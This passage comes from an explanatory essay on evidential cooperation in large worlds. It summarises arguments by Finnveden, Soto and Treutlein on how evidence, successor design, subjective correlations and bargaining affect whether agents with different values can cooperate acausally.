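Finnveden thinks the lesson of the button game extends to much larger cases. If several agents think they might have influence on Alice, she should investigate the facts this depends on and favour the agents who turn out to have influence. Weak evidence should only change how readily she helps. Suppose the buttons could only raise each influence from 0.5 to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3. Without evidence, Alice should help Carol when Carol would gain more than twice what Alice gives up. The threshold should fall to about 1.4 times if Carol's influence turns out to be 0.7, and rise to about 3.3 times if it turns out to be 0.3.

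However, Alice never needs to investigate her own influence on others, except when it is related to something else she wants to know. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild". It seems to imply that she should use her first guess about her own influence to decide how interested to be in such trades, and never revisit the question. He doubts that this is quite right, but thinks it is closer to the truth than he had expected, and says he is still puzzled. He finds it somewhat reassuring that in symmetrical cases agents do investigate whether they are correlated enough to cooperate.

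His comparison with a market, where having influence on someone is like wanting their goods, makes the conclusion less strange. If people learn more about how useful the goods are, the goods can go to those who value them most, which benefits the group. But learning this also shifts wealth towards people whose goods turn out to be useful. If everyone starts with the same expectations, each person's expected gain from this shift is zero, and they would rather avoid it if they dislike risk.

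As a seller, Alice wants to know who values her goods. She doesn't need to know whose goods she will value, as long as her suppliers can find out. Finnveden suggests that it may be best for everyone to fix their bargaining power based on their present beliefs before investigating, but he has not shown that this is optimal.

### Evidence that preserves influence and evidence that destroys it

When Alice estimates Carol's influence on her, she must also avoid treating her own decision as already known. Otherwise she will conclude, as she would have with Bob, that Carol has no influence on her, and so that she has no reason to help Carol. If all three reasoned like this, nobody would pay.

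Finnveden proves that a large class of evidence doesn't have this effect. Using Carol's probabilities, her influence on Alice is

P(Alice pays | Carol pays) − P(Alice pays | Carol doesn't).

Suppose that Alice can look at some evidence, and let e be one possible result. We can rewrite Carol's influence as a sum over the possible results:

Σ [P(e | Carol pays) × P(Alice pays | Carol pays, e) − P(e | Carol doesn't) × P(Alice pays | Carol doesn't, e)].

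If every result is equally likely whether or not Carol pays, both P(e | Carol pays) and P(e | Carol doesn't) equal P(e). The sum then becomes

Σ P(e) × [P(Alice pays | Carol pays, e) − P(Alice pays | Carol doesn't, e)],

which is Carol's average influence after Alice has seen the result. Such evidence can raise or lower Carol's influence, but it can't do either on average. Alice will care more about Carol in some cases and less in others, rather than predictably losing interest in her.

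The no-prediction assumption is that Carol's choice doesn't change the probability of any result. Finnveden guesses that, under this assumption, Alice can safely use any information except her own choice and its causal consequences.

Two of the earlier examples illustrate the difference, though this use of them is not Finnveden's. If Alice finds out whether Bob is a near-copy or a stranger, her influence becomes 1 or 0, so it still averages 0.5. In the other example, her influence of 0.64 came only from her doubt about whether 90% or 10% of people pay. If she learned from a survey which figure was right, her influence would be zero either way. The survey fails Finnveden's condition because, by her own probabilities, a result of 90% is more likely if she pays than if she doesn't. Agents who want to cooperate can therefore safely study how others reason, but should be wary of learning how agents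 like them usually choose.

Evidence can harm agents even when it leaves their correlations unchanged, if it tells them too much about their bargaining position. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power. Suppose that exactly one of them will be able to pay $1 to give the other $3, and that each has an influence of 0.5. Before they know who will gain power, committing to pay costs each of them 50 cents on average and brings an expected 75 cents. If Alice first learns that she will have the power, she won't commit, because Bob has nothing to offer her. If she looks too early, that is evidence that Bob does too, and both would lose a deal worth 25 cents each.

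### What an agent wants from its successor

Information can also change whom an agent is correlated with. Alice's later self might then have reason to help agents whom Alice herself has no reason to help. We can most easily see what Alice would want her later self to do by supposing that she can design the agent that will act for her.

In Finnveden's test case, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a dilemma in which each can pay $1 to give the other $10. Each successor can be either a program that always defects or an agent that follows "updateless" EDT, meaning it evaluates its options using its deployer's original probabilities. If Alice and Bob both choose updateless agents, the two agents will almost certainly act alike. Neither side can observe anything about the other's choices. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys the updateless agent.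 She also thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about his choice or about what any successor does.

An updateless successor would pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4, through its correlation with Bob's successor. But Alice has no such correlation, so she expects the same amount from Bob's side whichever successor she deploys. Since a successor that pays would cost her $1, she chooses the one that defects.

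The result would be different if Alice were correlated with Bob when choosing. Suppose that deploying a program that always pays made it 0.5 more likely that he does the same. She would expect to gain $4 by deploying it, even though the programs have no decisions left to make and so no influence of their own. (This variation is not Finnveden's.)

Finnveden concludes from his test case that an EDT agent wants its successor to help whoever the agent was correlated with when it chose the successor. He only suspects that this holds in general. The conclusion also depends on the no-prediction assumption, because if each side could see what the other had deployed, Alice would do much better by deploying the updateless agent.

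Such a successor still has reason to gather evidence. The parent would want it to find out which agents had influence on the parent when it chose, and to help those agents more. To do this, the successor has to ignore what the parent chose and anything caused by that choice. Finnveden isn't sure exactly what procedure it should follow.

People can't usually design their successors, but Alice's future self is similar to a successor. Today's Alice wants to help agents who influence her today, while tomorrow's Alice will want to help those who influence her then. So today's Alice should investigate Carol's influence only if the answer matters to both of them. If Carol influences only today's Alice, tomorrow's Alice won't act on the information, and if Carol influences only tomorrow's Alice, today's Alice doesn't want her to act on it. The information could also matter to both if it concerns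 two different agents with the same values, for instance if one stapler may influence Alice today and another may influence her tomorrow.

### Different starting beliefs about one fact

Evidence can also help agents who begin with different estimates. Finnveden returns to the $1-for-$3 dilemma, with an influence of 0.5 if some fact is true and 0.1 if it is false. Alice thinks the fact has a 10% chance of being true, and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance, so her average influence is 0.14 and his is 0.3. The product of these two influences and the two leverages of 3 is about 0.38, so without evidence no terms would suit them both.

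If both find out and pay only if the fact is true, Alice expects to gain 5 cents and Bob 25 cents, before the cost of the evidence. They can therefore cooperate if the evidence costs less than 5 cents. Alice is sceptical, so she thinks the deal will rarely go ahead, but she still expects to gain when it does. Both would investigate if the price were low enough, unless one of them is certain that the fact is false. At a price between 5 and 25 cents, only Bob would want to investigate. In that case, Finnveden thinks it would probably be wrong to treat their decisions to investigate as analogous.

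This works because Alice and Bob agree on what the fact would imply about their influence. Finnveden finds it plausible that people who now disagree would often agree "on reflection", but he admits it is unclear what this means. People who would still disagree after learning every relevant fact can't reach agreement by gathering evidence.

Different starting beliefs also create an opportunity to bet. Suppose Alice still pays if the fact is true, but Bob now pays only if it is false. Alice is 90% confident that it is false, so she expects to pay 10 cents and to gain 0.9 × 0.1 × $3, or 27 cents, from her influence on Bob. Her expected net gain rises from 5 cents to 17. Bob thinks both possibilities are equally likely, so he still expects to gain 25 cents. If he were 60% confident that the fact is true, he would prefer the bet too, because it would raise his expected gain from 30 cents to 50.

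Finnveden notes that agents with wrong beliefs can lose a lot by betting this way, as with any other bet. He suspects that such bets require the agents to have different priors, not just different information. Robert Aumann proved that people who share a prior cannot keep disagreeing about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge.

### How evidence changes the condition for a deal

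Finnveden's follow-up, *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*, extends his condition for a deal to agents who can gather evidence about their correlations. Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on ECL, *Overview* (2017, since extended), dates it to 2023. The condition below is an inference from his other posts, not his own formula.

Suppose the evidence is free and preserves average influence, and that Alice and Bob agree on how likely each result is. As in the button game, Alice does her part of the deal only when Bob's influence on her is at its highest, and he does his part only when her influence on him is at its highest. Let u be the probability that Alice has to do her part and v the probability that Bob has to do his. With c_AB and c_BA now standing for these highest values, Alice expects to gain if

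v × c_AB × g_A > u × l_A,

and Bob expects to gain if

u × c_BA × g_B > v × l_B.

If either agent can scale their part, we can combine these as before. The probabilities cancel, and suitable terms exist exactly when

(highest c_AB) × (highest c_BA) × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1.

This is the earlier condition for two agents, with each agent's average influence replaced by its highest possible influence. No other policy can satisfy it more easily, because no result gives either agent more influence. In the $1-for-$1.50 game, the average influence of 0.5 gives 0.56, which rules out a deal, while the highest influence of 0.9 gives 1.82, which allows one. If the agents disagree about how likely the results are, u and v no longer cancel, and the remaining factor can make a bet attractive.

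If agents have to pay to find out how correlated they are, the expected gains must also cover that cost. This matters most when the favourable result is unlikely. If Alice and Bob thought there was only a 10% chance that their influence was 0.9, the deal would be worth 3.5 cents to each of them, less than the 5 cents they would each have to pay to find out.

Large populations can benefit from evidence too. In the earlier example, 90% of clippers had one style of reasoning, 90% of staplers had the other, and agents didn't know their own style. The influence ratio was about 0.05, far too low for a deal with leverages of 6 and 1.

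Suppose everyone can find out their own style. Alice then learns that she has full influence on every agent with her style and none on anyone else. Among agents with her style, the influence ratio is 1, so leverages of 6 and 1 are enough. If the two populations are equally large and Alice has the usual clipper style, there are nine clippers for every stapler in her group. For each paperclip a clipper gives up, a stapler would have to make 9 to 54 paperclips. A stapler who can't make that many can make fewer if each clipper gives up less. In the other group, where staplers are in the majority, each stapler would have to make only about 0.11 to 0.67 paperclips for each one a clipper gives up.

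Learning their style doesn't change anyone's average influence. Before Alice learned hers, she had an influence of 0.82 on other clippers and 0.18 on staplers, and these are still her averages over what she might learn. But each group can now make its own deal, on terms that suit its mix of values. DiGiovanni's worry that agents are mostly correlated with those who share their values is therefore weaker if agents can identify the exceptions. They would still have to work out how common each set of values is among the agents who reason as they do, which Buhler thinks is nearly impossible.

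## Disagreements about correlation that no fact settles

Evidence could lead Alice and Bob to agree about their influence because they already agreed on what each fact would imply about it. In *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, a sequence of online posts, Martín Soto argues that agents can also disagree about these implications, and that there may be no correct answer. He therefore calls evidential correlations subjective.

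### Estimates about choices that nobody makes

Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that face a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. They are about equally complex, so Alice can't easily work out what Bob will do and has to look for clues. If his program defects whenever it hits an error, he is slightly more likely to defect. If the same training process produced both programs, they are more likely to act alike. The correlation consists only of her beliefs about which combinations of choices are likely.

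Alice's influence on Bob is the difference between p₁, her probability that he cooperates if she does, and p₀, her probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. But a deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If Alice's program in fact cooperates, it was never mathematically possible for it to defect, so p₀ is a belief about an impossible situation, although she couldn't know this before deciding.

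We could in principle work out what would follow from different laws of physics by writing down the new laws and calculating. Soto contrasts this with asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. No calculation can answer that question, because the supposition contradicts the mathematics we would use. Someone who had seen a proof that such a digit would make the theorem false would say no, and someone who hadn't might say 50%. The answer depends on how much mathematics we hold fixed, and nothing seems to determine the right amount.

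In practice, people rely on rules of thumb that have worked on questions they could check. Mathematicians, for example, use such rules to judge which line of research is promising. Soto thinks estimates of correlation are a by-product of rules like these, and experience corrects them only weakly.

For example, suppose two observers agree that p₁ is 0.9, but one thinks p₀ is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.8. In the $1-for-$3 dilemma, the first would put Alice's influence at 0.6 and expect her to gain 80 cents by paying. The second would put it at 0.1 and expect her to lose 70 cents. If Alice pays and then sees what Bob did, she learns something about p₁, which the observers already agreed on, but nothing directly about p₀. In ECL she never sees what Bob did, so she has even less evidence.

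Two agents might disagree because one of them is wrong about something they could check, such as how often Bob's program hits an error. Soto expects capable agents to correct most such mistakes. He is more worried about agents who use different rules but predict everything checkable equally well. These agents could still give quite different answers about choices that nobody makes.

### How strongly experience pushes agents to agree

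Such differences could make cooperation fail repeatedly. In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She predicts from her rules of thumb that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, however, has concluded that he would have reciprocated. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested, and the same thing can happen the next time they meet.

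This example allows more testing than ECL does. Bob would react to something he observed, so someone could run his program with a false report that Alice had committed herself and see what it did. In ECL, Bob receives no report to alter, and the question is what Alice's choice indicates about a decision he makes without any information about hers.

Soto is confident that correlations are subjective in this sense, but says it is an open question how weak the pressures on agents' estimates are. His argument shows that capable agents could settle on different ways of assigning correlations, but not that they would. If nearly all the rules that predict mathematics well also give similar correlations, these agents will mostly agree, and his argument will matter less in practice.

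Selection could also lead agents to agree about their correlations if those who cooperate do better, but it would have to act through dilemmas between agents who interact. The gains from ECL can't create this pressure, because Alice makes sacrifices where she is and the benefits arise in places that have no effect on her survival or training. What agents learn from interacting would then have to carry over to how they treat distant strangers.

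Another remedy is for agents to act at random now and then, so that they sometimes see the results of choices they would normally avoid. If Alice cooperated at random and Bob responded well, she would learn that cooperation works. Soto notes that this has drawbacks, and that a random defection could also end a working arrangement. ECL adds two further problems: Alice doesn't see the response, and her random choice tells her little about what similar agents choose deliberately.

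*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which is about bargaining between powerful AI systems, similarly accepts that experience alone won't correct a system's attitudes to decision theory. It asks whether later systems' incentives could therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier systems or of humans.

The agenda focuses on changes to bargaining that leave every agent better off, whatever strategies the agents started with. Agents can benefit from such a change without agreeing on what is fair. But each agent must still want to adopt it, and the known conditions for this include assumptions about the agents' beliefs that may not hold. The approach also relies on verifiable commitments, which agents in ECL can't make to one another.

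### A coalition that disagrees about a third agent

Soto also considers how agents who can talk might settle a disagreement about correlation. In his example, A and B both follow EDT and must decide together whether to take an action. Part of the reason to take it is that it would be evidence that a third agent, C, does something they want. A thinks the correlation with C is strong, and B thinks it is weak. Soto says that researchers who study such trades have often been in this position. They might consider devoting a few resources to paperclips, as evidence that a distant AI that wants paperclips devotes a few to human happiness, but have different intuitions about how strong the evidence would be.

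A and B are estimating the same quantity, the coalition's influence on C, whereas Alice and Bob were estimating two different quantities in their earlier disputes. Suppose the act lowers each agent's utility by 1 and C's response raises it by 2. If A estimates the influence at 0.8 and B at 0.2, A expects to gain 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and B expects to lose 0.6.

A and B could look for another act they agree on. If a different act required each of them to give up only 0.1 and their estimates stayed the same, A would expect to gain 1.5 and B 0.3. Soto sets this option aside because it avoids the disagreement. It may still be sensible, and it resembles CLR's advice to look for ways of helping others that require little sacrifice. But A and B may not have an act available that requires less sacrifice.

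They could also average their estimates. The simple average is 0.5, at which the act has an expected gain of zero. If they give A's estimate twice the weight of B's, the joint estimate is 0.6 and they should act, but if they give B's twice the weight, it is 0.4 and they shouldn't. The decision therefore depends on whose judgement deserves more weight, and they can't work that out from the two estimates alone.

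Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, that methods that combine only people's credences ignore the evidence behind them, and that the same group credence can arise from many different bodies of evidence. Suppose an estimate of influence were simply the proportion of past cases in which the other agent turned out to be a near-copy. If A had found 8 near-copies in 10 cases and B had found 200 in 1,000 different cases, the combined proportion would be 208 in 1,010, or about 0.21. This is close to B's estimate of 0.20 because B has seen far more cases. But A and B have no such record for agents like C.

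Soto allows that the agents could combine more than their final estimates, for example by comparing the reference classes they used to reach them. They would then have to work out which parts of their reasoning contributed most to each estimate. He thinks this is an improvement and develops the idea further.

A and B might also make a trade based on their disagreement, although he doesn't discuss this. If C's response were worth 3 to each, A would expect to gain 1.4 and B to lose 0.4, so both would expect to gain if A paid B between 0.4 and 1.4 to take part. In the original example, A would pay at most 0.6 and B would need at least 0.6, so neither could gain. Both can expect to gain from such a payment exactly when the act looks worthwhile at the average of their two estimates. But this works only if A and B want different things. Researchers who both care only about total human happiness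 can't compensate each other by moving money between themselves.

### Comparing the ways of reasoning

Soto favours settling the disagreement by comparing the rules of thumb behind the estimates. A and B can't check directly what C does, but they can apply their rules to many other mathematical questions, including ones they don't care about, and see whose predictions are more accurate. They should then give more weight to the better rules when they think about C. They could keep track of which rules work continuously, so that they wouldn't need new tests for each decision.

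He describes this using logical induction, a model of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or disproving them. In the model, many simple strategies, called traders, bet on the claims. Traders that predict well gain money and so have more effect on the probabilities. A and B could each run their own traders, then combine the bets of the most successful ones from both groups.

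However, a trader might look good only because it has been competing against poor ones. A more thorough method is to put all the traders into a single market from the start, with starting weights that average A's and B's, and to show them everything either agent has observed. This takes much more computation. The less thorough method may do almost as well if A and B specialise in separate areas of mathematics.

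Both methods assume that rules that predict well on questions with known answers will also predict well on questions about choices nobody makes. Soto accepts that a rule could be badly wrong in any one case, but points out that we rely on this kind of generalisation all the time. He thinks the method would probably be hard to carry out but is the best we can hope for philosophically, though he sees a small chance that everyone has overlooked some objective standard.

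The method also requires A and B to learn a lot about reasoning without learning what C does. If they became certain of C's output, their acts would no longer be evidence about it. Soto avoids this problem by assuming that C is far too complex for them to predict. He concedes that it could arise in other cases, because the only way to learn a good rule for comparing two possibilities may be to learn that one of them never happens.

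A more basic difficulty is that track records settle the dispute only if they differ. His worry was most serious for agents who do equally well on everything they can check. If A's and B's rules have equally good records, there is no reason to favour either, and weighting them equally again gives an estimate of 0.5 and an expected gain of zero. The method can therefore correct poor reasoning about correlation, but it can't remove the freedom to choose between equally successful rules, which is what made correlations subjective.

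In the comments, a reader asked how this would apply to a dilemma between near-copies, one of whom thinks they are probably correlated while the other thinks they probably aren't. The reply was that the two could still share their rules of thumb, but that the case is harder to explain because each is asking a slightly different question. They would first have to find out how much of the difference between their estimates is a disagreement, since c_AB and c_BA can differ even if both agents have the same beliefs. In ECL they can't share anything, so each could at most try to imagine what they would conclude if they merged their ways of reasoning, which would require knowing how the other reasons.

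### Whether a shared prior or shared evidence would help

If Alice and Bob had a common prior and the same information, they would agree about every conditional probability, provided the prior gave each possible choice a nonzero probability. But the prior would have to cover both the facts they can check and how the outputs of different programs are correlated, which is what they disagree about. Assuming a common prior therefore removes the disagreement without explaining how real agents would overcome it.

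The agents also can't reach agreement by becoming perfect reasoners. If each could work out everything that follows from the other's code, each would know what the other was going to do and would have no influence over it. ECL requires agents who are still uncertain about some logical consequences of what they know, and such agents' estimates of correlation can depend on their rules of thumb.

Shared evidence about how agents reason is more promising. Suppose two observers agree that Alice and Bob are each 50% likely to cooperate, but one puts their influence at 0.6 and the other at 0.1. The first should expect 80% of pairs like this to make matching choices, and the second should expect 55%. The observers could count how often choices match across many pairs of similar agents, even though they can't rerun Alice's decision with a different result. With enough pairs, they could tell which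 of them was closer.

This is a good reply as long as the observers agree on which pairs are similar. Suppose agents with the same decision theory match 80% of the time, while agents from different evolutionary origins match 55% of the time. Bob shares Alice's decision theory but not her origin. If the records include many pairs like Alice and Bob, the observers can look up how often such pairs match. If they don't, one observer may rely on the shared decision theory and the other on the different origins, so their estimates of the correlation will be 0.6 and 0.1, as before.

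Part of the disagreement then comes from ignorance, which more data would reduce. But people have no data on agents in other parts of the universe, and may never have any.

Philosophers also dispute whether the same evidence can make opposite conclusions rational for different people. Roger White has argued that it can't. If he is right, and if this extends to estimates of correlation, at least one of the two observers has misjudged the evidence. Correlations would then be less subjective in principle, but this would help Alice and Bob only if they could tell which estimate was mistaken.

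This kind of disagreement also limits how much evidence can bring observers into agreement in cases like Finnveden's. The two observers might disagree as much as before even after seeing Bob's entire program.

### Correlations that form during the decision

So far, each agent has estimated its influence, however shakily, and then used the estimate to choose. Treutlein sets aside the question of how anyone could tell whether two decisions are dependent, but doubts that estimating and choosing can be fully separated. What Alice should infer about Bob depends partly on how she decides to respond to him, so she has to make some choices while forming the beliefs that are supposed to guide them.

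The $1-for-$5 game shows how this might matter, though the example is not Treutlein's. With influences of 0.5, Alice and Bob both expect to gain from any transfer between $2 and $2.50. Suppose one plausible rule recommends $2.10 and another recommends $2.40. If both players lean towards the first rule, Alice's following it is good evidence that Bob follows it too, while her choosing $2.40 is only weak evidence about what Bob does. If both lean towards the second rule, the reverse is true. Either set of beliefs therefore supports following the rule the players already lean towards.

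The players would also prefer different beliefs to be correct. Alice expects to gain 20 cents at $2.40 but only 5 cents at $2.10, whereas Bob expects to gain 10 cents at $2.40 and 40 cents at $2.10. Alice can't just adopt the beliefs that suit her, but if she resolves to refuse anything below $2.40, her resolution may be evidence about how agents like Bob respond to such resolutions. Bob can resolve to send no more than $2.10 for the same reason, and if both do so, they have no deal.

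If correlations form in this way, the conditions for a deal can show whether a given set of beliefs would make given terms worthwhile for everyone, but not which beliefs Alice and Bob will have, because those beliefs come partly from the same reasoning that selects the terms.

Treutlein concludes that no principled line separates ECL from acausal trade, in which agents negotiate and enforce agreements by simulating one another. He thinks that only superhuman AI systems are likely to be capable of such trade, but that forming beliefs for ECL raises similar questions. He still considers it prudent for people to have conditional beliefs, and suggests improving them by thinking about what agents would believe about one another and by imagining how they would bargain. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected the problem to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans,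 and thought it had been discussed too little in writing on the subject.

A commenter on the coalition case argues that agents should set up their correlations deliberately. If A wants to influence C, it should find another computation that C might already be attending to and let it guide A's actions too. The computation then works like a contract or an arbitrator. A and C don't need to understand each other in detail, as long as both understand the arbitrator and commit to following its results before knowing them. On this view, learning C's output needn't end the trade, because the trade depends on what the arbitrator is uncertain about.

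Distant agents could in principle use this method, since they can all run the same abstract computation. Such a computation could include the Nash bargaining solution. But the agents could follow a great many different computations, and Alice's choice of one helps her only if it is evidence that Bob follows the same one.
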